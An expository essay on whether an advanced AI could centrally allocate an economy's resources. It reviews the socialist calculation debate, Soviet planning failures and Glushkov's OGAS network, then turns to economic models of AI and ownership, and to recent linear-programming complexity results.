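# Central versus distributed control of resource allocation under advanced AI

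## The question, and why human central planners failed

Resource allocation is the division of scarce inputs, such as labour, steel, land or electricity, among competing uses. Under central control, one authority decides the division, while under distributed control, many separate units make their own choices, and prices, contracts or rules coordinate those choices. Most real economies mix the two. Economists began to argue seriously about the right mixture after the First World War, when socialist parties proposed to run whole industries from a single office. The Soviet Union tried this for six decades from the late 1920s. Advanced AI has reopened the argument because it might manage what those offices could not. The question is whether one AI system could direct the use of resources in an economy or another large system while many smaller units keep making their own decisions.

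Such a system would be a central controller, meaning a single system with authority over how resources are divided among many subsystems. A subsystem may be a firm, a region, a machine or an AI agent, as long as it receives resources and makes some decisions itself.

If a region can generate only 1,000 megawatts on a winter evening when its factories would use 1,200, some of them must use less. An aluminium smelter can give up part of its supply for an hour or two, but after several hours the metal in its pots begins to freeze, which is ruinous. A bakery with bread in the ovens cannot wait. A foundry was going to shut a furnace for repairs next week and could as easily do it tonight, but only the foreman knows that. A central controller could send each factory a quota, or the price of electricity could rise until total demand fell to 1,000 megawatts, with each manager deciding what to switch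 off. Both methods reduce consumption to the same total, but only quotas require the controller to find out about the furnace.

### Four things that can be central

Discussions of "central planning" tend to conflate ownership, information, calculation and authority. Ownership determines who holds title to the power stations and factories and who takes the gains and losses. Information concerns where the facts about supplies, needs and methods end up. Calculation turns those facts into an allocation. Authority consists of decision rights, which are rights to settle particular questions, such as how many megawatts the smelter draws tonight.

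A system can be central in one of these and distributed in another. Many wholesale electricity markets have distributed ownership but central calculation. Different companies own the power stations and choose their own offers, while a single grid operator collects the offers, computes which stations should run and sends out instructions. A state that owned every factory but let the managers pick their own inputs at posted prices would have central ownership but distributed authority.

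The distinction matters to the oldest dispute in the field. Economists of the Austrian school, a market-minded tradition that began in Vienna, held that nobody can calculate rationally without private property. Denis (2014), in *Economic calculation*, searched their main texts for an argument for this claim and found only assertion. He contends that their reasoning requires "several control", meaning that many separate people each have power to decide over some of the resources. Public ownership is compatible with that. Similarly, an AI controller could have authority over every factory's electricity without owning any factory, or it could do all the calculating and leave decision rights with whoever already held them.

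### The calculation debate, 1920 to 1967

The debate began when Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, replied to Otto Neurath, a Viennese philosopher and economist who wanted the state to plan production in physical quantities, without money. Mises accepted that people under socialism could still swap beer for cinema tickets, so consumer goods would have prices of a sort. But he argued that goods used to make other goods, such as machines, coal, rails and steel, would not. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), who side with Mises, set out the argument in three steps in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*: without private property in the means of production, there is no market for them; without a market, no prices form that reflect how scarce each of them is; and without such prices, nobody can calculate which way of producing something is cheapest.

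Mises used the example of a railway. Building it uses up labour, iron, coal and machinery, and running it saves some other mixture of labour, fuel and equipment. Unless the planner can express both mixtures in a common unit, he cannot tell whether the railway saves more than it uses up. He might know exactly which consumer goods people needed most and still not know whether to get their electricity from a river or from a bigger coal mine. Friedrich Engels had proposed hours of labour as the unit. Mises objected with an example of two products that each take ten hours of labour in total. The first uses two units of a raw material, which take an hour each to produce, and eight more hours of labour. The second uses one unit of the same material and nine more hours. Measured in labour, the products are equal, although the first uses twice as much of a material that may be running out.

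Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, answered that a planning board could find the missing prices by trial and error. His scheme, which appeared as Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, kept a free market for consumer goods. The state owned the factories, and a Central Planning Board posted a price for every input. Managers had to choose the cheapest combination of inputs and to expand output until the cost of one more unit equalled its price. The Board then watched for shortages and gluts. In symbols, if *p* is the price of an input, *D* the amount that managers ask for at that price and *S* the amount available, the Board's rule is

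new *p* = old *p* + *k* × (*D* − *S*),

where *k* is a positive number that fixes how strongly the Board reacts. Faced with requests for 1,200 megawatts and a supply of 1,000, it raises the tariff, looks again, and goes on until the requests match the supply. At no point does it need to hear about the foundry's furnace. The price of this economy is that the Board no longer tells each factory what to use or how much to make, although it still sets the rate of investment and the volume of public goods. Parson (2020), in *Max*, describes the result as an odd, under-specified hybrid, which critics on the left thought not socialist enough and critics on the right thought naive about managers. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist and ally of Mises, belonged to the latter camp. He asked what would stop managers from cheating, and how many inspectors the state would need in order to check each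 reported cost against the costs the manager could have achieved.

Hayek's more lasting contribution concerned knowledge. Economists had been treating the planner's problem as one of logic, in which the resources, techniques and preferences are given and the planner must find the best allocation. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that nobody ever has these data in one place. Much of what matters is local knowledge, meaning facts about particular circumstances that people on the spot know first, or alone, such as that a machine stands idle part of the week or that a tramp steamer is about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey such facts to a central planner, because statisticians produce totals by ignoring differences of place and quality between the things they count, and a decision may depend on those differences.

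Hayek thought the man on the spot also needed information from the rest of the economy, since a foreman who knows his furnace knows nothing of the smelter. On Hayek's account, the foreman mainly needs to know how scarce each thing has become relative to the others, and he can learn that from prices. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of users use less of it, most of them without knowing the cause. Hayek even allowed that a single mind with all the information might conceivably reach the same solution. Denis finds a similar concession in Hayek's 1935 writing, which treats comprehensive planning as impracticable for humans but not logically contradictory. That is a weaker claim than Mises's "impossible", and it leaves open the possibility that a non-human planner could succeed.

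In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange wrote that if he were to rewrite his reply, it would be simply "so what's the trouble?" An electronic computer, he said, could solve the equations in under a second. He considered the market an old and clumsy computing device. In his view, it works as a feedback loop, measuring a result, comparing it with a target and adjusting, but its adjustments lag and overshoot, and they may never settle. He admitted that his 1936 scheme had simply assumed they would settle.

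The essay is more cautious than its famous line. Lange conceded that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, that building a large enough machine might cost too much, and that a computer's forecasts for consumer goods would have to be confirmed by the actual market. But he thought computers could do something for long-term investment that no market could. Planners would write down an objective function, a formal statement of what they wanted to maximise, such as the growth of national income, and the computer would calculate shadow prices. A shadow price is the gain in the objective from one more unit of a scarce resource, and it is derived from the plan without any trading.

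Whether this settled the dispute depends on what one thinks the dispute was about. In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Albert and Hahnel accept that modern computing resolves the old question in the planners' favour, but note that it was posed for a board with perfect knowledge of resources, techniques and social aims, whose every instruction people carried out. Professional opinion changed with events. A 1948 survey quoted by Denis found general agreement that Mises's argument had little force. Boettke and colleagues recall that in 1990, as the Soviet bloc was collapsing, the American socialist economist Robert Heilbroner wrote that Mises had been right. Neither verdict distinguishes between the several ways human planning can fail, which the Soviet record makes it possible to examine separately.

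### What went wrong in Soviet planning

Central planning had some successes, since under it the Soviet Union industrialised and built a military that only the United States rivalled, although Braguinsky argues that an unofficial system of incentives and informal property rights, working alongside the official one, did much to make this possible. Central planning worked best where the state had a few overriding aims and was willing to commit whatever resources they required. It did badly at supplying ordinary goods without waste, where planners faced constraints on knowledge, calculation, incentives and adaptation.

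The planners' main tool was the material balance. For each important product, the state planning committee, Gosplan, drew up a sheet listing sources (output, stocks, imports) against uses (industry, construction, households, exports). When uses exceeded sources, officials cut somebody's allocation or raised somebody's output target. Gosplan kept roughly two thousand such balances in the later Soviet decades, and the ministries below it kept more. Yuri Maltsev, an economist who had worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, reports in a fiercely partisan foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises that the government set 22 million prices. On those figures, each Gosplan balance covered an average of about eleven thousand priced items. A sheet for steel pipe could balance while half the building sites in the country had pipe of the wrong diameter. People at each site knew which diameter they needed,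 but that knowledge did not reach the planners.

Even with perfect figures, the balances posed a problem of arithmetic, because each one depended on the others. Suppose that a unit of electricity takes half a unit of coal to produce, and a unit of coal takes a fifth of a unit of electricity. Households are to have 100 more units of electricity. The power stations need 50 units of coal; the mines then need 10 more units of electricity; that takes another 5 units of coal, and so on. The full answer is about 111 units of electricity and 56 of coal. A planner who stops after the first round orders 100 and 50, the mines take their 10, and the households get 90. For the whole economy the relation is

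*x* = *Ax* + *y*,

where *x* lists the total output of every product, *y* lists what final users are to receive, and *A* is the table of inputs that each product requires per unit. Two products are easy. With two thousand, officials using pencils and calculating machines could follow the chain for only a step or two before the planning year began, and they covered the remaining gaps by cutting users of low priority, typically the makers of consumer goods.

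Setting prices added to the planners' work. To review 22 million prices once a year, officials would have had to settle 88,000 every working day. In practice, the government's general revisions of wholesale prices came many years apart, in 1955, 1967 and 1982. Maltsev also repeats a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko, a leading advocate of mathematical planning, that a fully balanced and detailed plan for the coming year would be ready, with the help of computers, in 30,000 years.

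Faster computation would not have corrected the planners' figures, which came from people with a stake in them. Soviet managers earned bonuses for meeting the plan, so they had reason to understate to the ministry what their factories could produce and to ask for more inputs than they needed. They also had reason to meet the target as written, whether or not the result was useful. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained in 1959 that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan counted them by the tonne. Changing the measure created a different problem. The 1965 reform, which was the starting point for Domar's *On the Optimal Compensation of a Socialist Manager* (1972), replaced the output target with a sales target and put more weight on profit. Sales were a better measure than tonnage, but shortages led customers to buy nearly anything, so sales were a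 weaker guide to quality than they would have been elsewhere.

Managers had another reason to hold back. Planners set next year's target partly by looking at this year's output, a practice called the ratchet because targets went up more readily than they came down. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, considers it nearly universal in economic planning and models the manager's choice over many periods. For example, a manager might receive 100 roubles for each tonne above target, while planners close 30 per cent of the gap between target and output every year. One extra tonne earns the manager 100 roubles now but raises next year's target by 0.3 of a tonne, which reduces the bonus by 30 roubles that year, 21 the year after, about 15 the year after that, and so on. If the manager discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, these losses add up to 75 roubles,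 leaving a net reward of 25 roubles for the extra tonne.

The economist David Granick argued from statistics in 1980 that Soviet planners did not behave this way. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* disputes this with East German data, in which officials changed targets after the fact, partly in response to performance. It also interprets Granick's own Soviet sources as evidence for the ratchet. If officials revised targets after seeing results, a good month could hurt a manager even sooner than the worked case implies.

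Waste had a separate cause, which the Hungarian economist János Kornai called the soft budget constraint. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must cover its costs or close, and a soft one if its managers can count on the state to make up a loss through subsidies, tax relief, easy credit or a higher official price. Socialist states seldom let a large enterprise fail, so managers had little reason to economise and good reason to hoard workers and materials against the next shortage, which made the shortages worse. Official accounting could also encourage waste. According to Maltsev, planners set an enterprise's profit as a percentage of its costs. At 10 per cent, a factory that spent 100 million roubles would earn 10 million, and if it wasted another 50 million, it would earn 15 million.

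Kornai's point counts against Lange's scheme as well as the Soviet one. A smelter that expects a rescue will go on drawing power however high the Board sets the tariff, so the trial-and-error rule keeps raising the price without reducing demand. Kornai's point is also the best answer to Denis. Several control may be all that calculation strictly requires, but somebody has to stand to lose when a decision turns out badly, and private ownership has been the usual way to arrange that. Whether public owners could commit to letting their own firms close is an open question that Denis's argument does not address.

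The planners were also slow to respond to change. Mises noted that an unchanging society could do without economic calculation, since it could repeat last year's allocation forever, and Hayek held that economic problems arise only because things change. An annual plan handled steady growth in familiar products fairly well. But when a supplier failed partway through the year, the factory had to wait for a revised allocation or send an unofficial fixer to barter for parts. New products fared worse. A manager who stopped a line to retool immediately lost output and his bonus, and if the new line worked, planners raised his targets, which took away much of the gain.

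Planners also had to find out what was worth making. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts that Sony launched the Walkman in 1979 although its own surveys showed no demand for a tape player that could not record. The essay argues that existing data could not have revealed the demand because the product helped to create it. One hit proves little, and many companies have ignored their market research and lost money. But a market economy lets many people make such bets with their own capital, whereas a Soviet inventor had to convince a ministry. Mises had observed in 1920 that state enterprises adopted improvements mainly because they could see private firms using them.

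### Glushkov's unbuilt network

Soviet scientists saw the problem of calculation clearly and proposed to automate it. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer, suggested linking computers at large factories and government agencies into one management system for the whole economy; Khrushchev never backed it, according to *A lost cyber utopia* (2020). Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in 1962 and worked on it until he died twenty years later. His network, known by its Russian initials as OGAS, was to gather economic data from across the country and help to manage production with them. Officials debated it from 1962 to 1970 and then turned down part of it, as Santos Junior (2024), in *A Internyet comunista*, relates. (Chile's socialist government attempted something smaller with telex machines in the early 1970s.)

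Accounts differ on why OGAS failed. The Cosmos Institute says it failed because the budget came to more than a trillion of today's dollars and the authorities did not believe Glushkov's promise that the system would repay its cost several times over. According to the MIT Press Bookstore's summary of his book on the project, the historian Benjamin Peters blames unregulated competition among self-interested institutions and bureaucrats. The two explanations are compatible, since a ministry that disliked a project could always object to its price. Peters's explanation is more instructive for central controllers in general. A network that showed Moscow every enterprise's actual stock would have threatened the people whose cooperation it needed, and those people sat on the committees that decided whether it went ahead. The reformers' difficulty, according to the historian Slava Gerovitch, quoted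 in *A lost cyber utopia*, was that they had "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined."

If the state had built OGAS, the network would have sped up both the arithmetic of the material balances and the delivery of data to Moscow, but managers would still have padded their figures.

### Which of the constraints were human

The case for an AI controller depends on how much of this failure came from the limits of human planners. Trouble with the arithmetic plainly did. A present-day laptop can easily solve two thousand simultaneous equations, and much larger systems are within reach, so Lange has largely won this part of the argument, at least where planners can write the equations down. Some of the delay was also human, because allocations waited on paperwork and meetings. A machine that recomputed the plan every few minutes would not have left a factory idle until the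 ministry's next meeting.

It is less clear how much of the knowledge problem AI could solve. Gosplan could not have read a daily report from every building site, but a machine can, so details such as pipe diameters might now reach the centre. It is harder to say the same of tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, or of facts that do not exist until somebody acts, such as the demand for the Walkman. Economists and technologists disagree sharply about how well AI can handle either.

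Of the reasons central planning failed, poor incentives had the least to do with limited human intelligence. Parson imagines an AI called Max that has unlimited computing power and sends every firm its inputs and output quota. The quantities match perfectly, but managers still cut quality, skim off inputs and push costs on to others wherever Max cannot see. Max could specify their work more tightly, but would then lose the benefits of having managers. In Parson's view, no advance in computation would solve these problems, because they come from subsystems that have their own interests and know things the controller does not. On the winter evening when the grid is 200 megawatts short, an AI could instantly compute the best cuts if it knew about the furnace. But the foreman has good reason not to mention the slack if admitting to it means a smaller quota next winter.

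## What advanced AI changes about knowledge and calculation

A sensor on the foundry's furnace could transmit its condition to the grid controller whether or not the foreman mentioned the coming repair. Knowledge that only he used to have would then reach the centre, which would weaken the case for leaving the decision with him. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) turns this intuition into a model of when a headquarters should own the assets that other people work with. The model concerns AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can do, so it addresses where the technology may lead, not the software firms were running in 2025.

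### The gain from coordination

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the people running two of its cafés. They first agree on who owns the cafés. Each then invests effort that no contract could fully specify, such as learning a neighbourhood's tastes. Finally, they produce something together and divide the proceeds.

The division affects how much effort each party makes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory. Under this rule, each party receives what its arrival adds to the total, averaged over every order in which the three could arrive one at a time. In a third of the orders, a manager arrives last and completes the full team. In a sixth, she arrives second, after headquarters. In the other half, she arrives before headquarters and adds only what she could make alone, because the two managers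 cannot team up without headquarters. Ownership makes a difference in that half, because a manager can make something alone if she owns her café but nothing if she works in somebody else's.

The coordination multiplier λ, which is at least 1, is the factor by which running the cafés jointly raises the return on effort. Some of this gain comes from simpler communication. Ten cafés need ten links if they all deal with a hub, but ninety if they all deal with each other directly, counting each direction separately. Posted prices also spare people most of those links, so this comparison slightly overstates the advantage of headquarters. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the return from working with headquarters that a manager could get on her own, and it lies between 0 and 1.

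Suppose that a little more effort from one manager would add $60 to what she and headquarters could make with her café, and that α is 0.3, so that without headquarters the same effort would add $18. If she owns the café, she can expect a sixth of the $60 plus half of the $18, which comes to $19. If headquarters owns both cafés, she loses the $18, but the $60 grows to $60 × λ, and her sixth of that is $10 × λ. Her share from the full team is the same in both cases. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to make the effort if λ is above 1.9. For any α, the condition is

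λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces the larger total whenever the condition holds. But the condition is not necessary. If headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers', central ownership can produce the larger total even when λ is too low to meet the condition.

### Knowledge that cannot leave the manager

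Now suppose each café also needs its manager's local knowledge and would produce nothing without it, and that she cannot hand this knowledge over because it consists of habits and impressions she could not write down. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, when it deals with one manager the other café is useless, because the only person who knows how to run it is absent. The multiplier λ therefore no longer affects the comparison. In the example, a manager still expects $19 from extra effort if she owns her café and $10 if she doesn't, while headquarters has the same incentive either way. Local ownership is therefore better, however large the possible gains from coordination.

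Hayek argued for leaving decisions to the man on the spot because he has the relevant knowledge. The model gives another reason to do so. In the model, the manager's knowledge also depends on her effort to acquire it, and she makes less effort if the benefit can go to somebody else.

AI weakens the result by making knowledge transferable. Software can now read and search records that used to sit in filing cabinets. It can infer tacit skills from evidence such as transcripts of sales calls, data from vehicles and recordings of where an expert looks. It also finds patterns that no person knew, as in fraud detection. When headquarters can hold a copy of what the manager knows, it can own both the café and the knowledge, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. This removes an obstacle to central ownership, but whether central ownership is better then depends on how much there is to coordinate.

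AI can also spread knowledge from the centre to local businesses. If a model that anyone can rent contains a head office's expertise in purchasing or accounting, an independent café can use that expertise too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this but expect coordination to favour the centre wherever the cafés depend heavily on one another. The possibility deserves more weight than they give it, because it would raise α. If a manager with an AI assistant could achieve alone 80 per cent of what she achieves with headquarters, instead of 30 per cent, the threshold for λ would rise from 1.9 to 3.4.

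### How much headquarters can process

Even with every fact to hand, a human head office can attend to only so many cafés. To capture this, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to *N* managers and let headquarters process at most *K* of their assets. It gains from coordination only on those. If the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to win when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

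In a chain of ten cafés with α at 0.3, if headquarters can handle only two cafés (*K* = 2), λ must exceed about 6.8, so coordination would have to make effort almost seven times as productive. The threshold falls to about 2.7 if headquarters can handle five cafés and about 1.4 if it can handle all ten. This condition too is sufficient but not necessary. AI raises *K* because models can process hundreds of pages at a time, look up relevant facts in much larger stores and work through them faster than any committee.

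The steep threshold at low *K* comes partly from the assumption that when headquarters owns a café it has no time for, its partnership with that café's manager produces nothing. A sensible owner would let the manager run the café. The model also compares only two arrangements, in which headquarters owns either every café or none. It does not include the option for a headquarters with time for two cafés to own two and leave the other eight alone. Such mixed arrangements matter most for a central controller that leaves many decisions to subsystems.

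Ownership matters in this theory only because contracts are incomplete. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, considers whether AI could overcome this incompleteness by simulating many possible futures and drawing up a plan for each. If it could, managers and headquarters might secure most of the gains from coordination by contract, and it would matter less who owned the ovens. Better AI could then support tighter coordination without larger firms, contrary to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction.

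### The evidence from retailing

Most of the evidence for the model comes from American shops. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies ran its stores using an expert system, a program built from explicit rules. The system determined when to mix dough, when to bake, which varieties to promote, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields described the store manager's responsibility as "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to its Arkansas headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 a system called Retail Link was generating each store's replenishment orders. Category managers at headquarters, rather than the people running the stores, chose what each store stocked.

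Ownership became more concentrated over the same period. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. The four largest firms' share of the sector rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Across the private sector, the comparable measure has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Other studies find that firms that spend heavily on information technology tend to grow, mainly in sales rather than staff.

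The two company histories are good evidence that decisions can move to headquarters when information becomes easier to obtain. The industry figures are weaker evidence because they measure ownership, and a chain can buy a hundred independent shops and still let each manager choose the stock. The chains could also have grown through bargaining power over suppliers or cheap credit for takeovers. Almost all of this happened before language models existed. The one case that involves modern AI is Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a language model made the key decisions for a small online shop and failed to turn a profit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think a later version could do much better, but they admit that past trends may not predict what stronger AI will do. They propose testing more directly whether firms that adopt AI then shift authority towards the centre.

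### Computing the plan

The capacity *K* lumps together taking in the facts and working out what to do about them. The second task is a matter of calculation, and mathematicians know a good deal about how hard it is. The basic tool is linear programming, which finds the best plan when all the relationships are proportional. It solves problems of the form

maximise *c* · *x*, subject to *Ax* ≤ *b*,

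where *x* and *A* are again the outputs and the inputs per unit, *c* lists the value of a unit of each product and *b* the amounts of each input available. On the winter evening when factories want more power than the region can generate, one entry in *b* is the 1,000 megawatts.

Computers have solved linear programming problems since the middle of the last century, but Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that the earlier guarantees on their speed were only "weakly polynomial". The number of steps could grow with the number of digits in the data, so measuring coal stocks to more decimal places might lengthen the calculation even if the plan covered no more products. OpenAI has since released a strongly polynomial algorithm, found by its AI, for which the number of arithmetic steps depends on the size of the problem and not on the digits. Kalai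 (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, dates the release to 24 November 2026. Huiberts counts finding such an algorithm among the two big open problems in optimisation. It changes little for economic planning, because planners don't need to measure stocks to so many decimal places.

The other problem concerned the simplex method, a long-established way of solving linear programs. It moves from corner to corner of the set of possible plans. OpenAI showed that in some cases no reasonably short route connects two corners, so the textbook version of the method can't be guaranteed to finish in polynomial time. Software used in practice differs from the textbook version, for instance by changing the numbers very slightly before it starts, and Huiberts thinks the result has limited practical relevance.

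A more serious worry has been that a full plan would be too large to compute. A plan for the 22 million items that the Soviet state priced, week by week for a year, would have more than a billion variables. In a 2012 essay, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that planning a modern economy in full would take too many operations, using a bound on which the work grows with about the 3.5th power of the number of variables. If a computer needed one second for a plan a thousandth of that size, the full plan would take it a thousand years. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, points out that this argument is out of date, because computer scientists proved a much better bound in 2019. The exponent is now about 2.37, which reduces the thousand years to about five months, and a thousand machines that shared the work perfectly would finish in under four hours. Real plans should be easier still,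 since most products use only a few others as inputs and software can ignore the rest. These are estimates from worst-case formulas, not timings of actual programs, but they greatly weaken the claim that the calculation is too large.

All-or-nothing decisions remain hard to calculate. Linear programming treats half a steelworks as producing half the steel, when it produces none. A planner deciding whether to build each of 50 plants has about a million billion combinations to consider, and with 300 plants there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that a standard problem of this yes-or-no kind is easier than theorists had believed. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the old assumption was that the time needed must grow like 2 to the power of *cn*, where *n* is the number of variables and *c*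 is some positive constant. The new method replaces *cn* with a constant multiple of *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). The improvement sets in very slowly. At a million variables, the factor that multiplies *n* is still not far below one, ignoring constants. Whether a fast method exists for all such problems is the question of P versus NP. OpenAI had released solutions to 372 other open problems earlier the same month, and Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) judged that they brought that question no closer to an answer.

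Large, indivisible investments do not favour the market over a planner, because firms do not find the best combination of them either. Each firm builds its steelworks on a forecast and hopes that its rivals have not done the same. A planner only has to improve on that result, which does not require finding the best combination. Electricity grid operators already decide which of several hundred power stations to switch on each day, and they accept a schedule that is provably close to the best.

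Faster solving doesn't improve the data. Somebody still has to fill in *A*, *b* and *c*, and a solver given the wrong figures will produce a plan that is optimal for those figures but not for the actual economy. Ova describes a central planner's difficulty as a dilemma between computation and truthful input, and concludes that better algorithms have eased only the computational side. Sensors help with *b*, at least for stocks that someone can count. The entries in *c* are harder to fill in because they are supposed to represent what people want.

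### Preferences that appear only in the choosing

One objection is that people often do not know what they want until they have to choose. Davidson borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. If someone asked what you would pay for a can of grapefruit sparkling water, you would probably have no answer. You would have one at an airport where cans cost $1.99 and there is a free drinking fountain, and you might have a different one after a five-mile walk in the sun. Kiesling argues that this knowledge comes into being in the situation, so no survey could have collected it beforehand. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, similarly argued in Project Syndicate in 2023 that markets create information as well as process it.

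The best reply to this objection is that a planner can predict what people will buy without reading their minds. To decide how many cans to send to the airport, it can use the weather, the number of passengers and last summer's sales. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that a shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but that Walmart's sales data can now give the executive the advantage. Davidson accepts that AI can make such forecasts and observes that people can make them too. This concedes most of the point for ordinary goods, where there are millions of past choices to learn from. The objection remains strong for rare purchases and unusual circumstances, where there is little data.

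Whether central planning can work also depends on how well the planner has to do. Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, requires that each of a thousand townspeople get exactly the car, or the alternative to a car, that they would have chosen in a free market. No actual market meets that standard, because dealers run out of the colour people want and manufacturers drop models that some drivers loved.

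Still, the planner has to learn preferences from something, and Martinelli complains that Lange was vague about what. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who have defended computerised planning since the late 1980s, propose using purchases. Workers in their scheme receive a certificate for each hour they work and spend the certificates on goods priced by the hours of labour that went into them. If coats that took ten hours to make sell out at ten certificates while hats pile up, the planning board makes more coats and fewer hats. Machine learning could speed up this feedback by adding online searches and purchase histories.

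This works for discovering demand for goods already in the shops. But it keeps a market for consumer goods, as Lange did, so it supports a mixture of central and local choice more than it supports full planning. It also gives no direct guidance on machines and materials, which consumers never buy. The scheme uses labour hours for those instead, and Mises's objection that labour hours ignore the scarcity of raw materials still applies.

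### Discovering what the data do not contain

New products are harder to plan for than hats and coats because nobody has bought them yet. Martinelli builds on this point by classifying agents by how they get their goals. A speed camera responds in a fixed way to one condition. A chess program varies its moves to reach a goal someone else set. A person who leaves the office on impulse to walk by a lake has set a new goal, which makes them what Martinelli calls a proactive agent. Martinelli argues that entrepreneurs are proactive in this sense and that a planned economy would have none.

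Planning software seems to support this. Martinelli takes as a template an algorithm that Gmeiner and Harper (2022) outlined. One component proposes ways to divide up the available resources, another predicts how each would affect the economy, and an optimiser ranks the results against goals that the planning board has fixed. The algorithm cannot change these goals. Martinelli infers that central planning is impossible in principle, no matter how good the AI.

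That inference relies on an assumption, made in a footnote, that machines with general intelligence are impossible in principle. Without that assumption, an AI planner could be proactive as well. The distinction is also less firm than it looks, because the entrepreneurs in the argument mostly pursue a fixed goal, profit, and invent new means to it. Sony's purpose, for example, stayed the same when it launched the Walkman. A planner with the fixed aim of pleasing consumers could likewise come up with a portable tape player, provided it could propose things that did not yet exist.

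Davidson doubts that it could. He argues that because AI learns from past data, it can weigh known risks but cannot handle real uncertainty, and that it cannot think outside the box because "the AI is the box". He cites a 2023 experiment in which language models failed to generalise beyond their training data. Later results count heavily against his argument, because the 372 mathematical problems that OpenAI's system solved were open, so their solutions were not in its training data. Computational Complexity adds, however, that the system solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given.

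But mathematics differs from commerce in a way that supports Davidson. A computer can check a proof in minutes, whereas the only way to find out whether people want a tape player that cannot record is to make some and put them on sale. If ideas became easy to generate, trials would still be the bottleneck. A central controller could run trials, perhaps thousands at once, but it would choose among the candidates with one model and one objective function, so an idea that its model underrated would get no trial anywhere. In a market, the same idea needs only one backer who disagrees with everyone else. A controller could imitate this by setting aside resources for ideas it considers poor, or by giving subsystems budgets to spend as they like. The second approach would decentralize some of the authority that central planning was supposed to collect.

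Markets may not keep this advantage without help. In the column for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu points out that the companies building large AI models themselves centralise information, and that much of humanity could end up getting its information from the same model. Investors who all consulted it might reject the same unfamiliar product, even with their capital in thousands of separate accounts. Acemoglu therefore thinks decentralisation may now need regulation to protect it, which is the opposite of the lesson most admirers of Hayek have drawn.

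### Planning without outside prices

A planner that learned from market data would lose its source of new data if it replaced the market. Suppose it has learned how canneries respond to tin shortages from years of purchases at changing prices. Once the planner allocates tin directly, canneries stop buying it, so there are no new purchases to learn from. The old data becomes less relevant with every new alloy and every new use for tin.

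The controller could respond by calculating shadow prices from its plan, but any errors in the plan's figures would carry over into those prices. It could experiment by giving some canneries 5 per cent less tin and measuring the change in their output. This would show how a cut affects output, but not what the canneries would have given up to avoid it. It could also leave part of the market open as a source of information, much as some companies put a few contracts out to tender to check their own workshops' costs. The objection is strongest against a planner that allocates everything, and hardly applies to a controller that allocates one input, such as electricity during a shortage, while people continue to trade everything else.

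The same consideration limits what one can infer from big companies. Some multinational firms are larger than some national economies, and they evidently plan well internally. Ronald Coase, the British economist who explained why firms exist, asked what stops them from growing into one big firm that makes everything. The Austrian economist Murray Rothbard, whom Davidson follows here, answered that a firm can judge whether a division is profitable only by looking at what outsiders charge for the same thing. An integrated oil company knows what its refinery should pay for crude because other companies buy and sell crude. If it absorbed all of them, it would have no outside price to use for comparison.

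Davidson illustrates this with General Motors, which introduced central controls over capital and inventories in the early 1920s. When demand fell in 1924, executives found that they had no reliable figures on how many of their cars customers were buying. Alfred Sloan, the company's president, hurriedly set up a system of dealer reports and paid an outside firm for data on new registrations. Davidson takes this as proof that internal planning needs information from outside markets. The episode does show that, but the missing information was a count of cars, not a price, and better reporting to the centre supplied it. A modern carmaker would have had the figures the same day. The episode is therefore closer to supporting central planning under AI than to refuting it.

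Rothbard's argument does not depend on the example, though, and it applies to the retail evidence. Walmart's planners could compare suppliers' offers, hire at the going wage and watch competitors' prices. Their success shows that a firm can plan a great deal inside a market, but it provides little support for replacing the market with planning.

### Predicting other machines

The last difficulty is that the firms and households a controller was trying to predict would have AI of their own. They could renegotiate contracts hourly, launch products in days and adjust to the controller's rules as soon as it published them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recognise this as a force against centralisation, because machines multiply the contingencies that any planner or contract has to cover. A controller may therefore have to become more capable just to plan as well as it did before. Communication delays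 also keep some decisions local, even when machines make every decision.

Their formula shows what this could mean. With ten units, a capacity of two and α at 0.3, the threshold for λ was about 6.8. Suppose that better AI multiplies the controller's capacity by ten, to twenty, but also lets ten times as many separate units form, for a total of a hundred. The threshold falls only slightly, to about 6.5. The important quantity is the controller's capacity relative to the system it has to manage, and there is no general reason why AI should increase one faster than the other.

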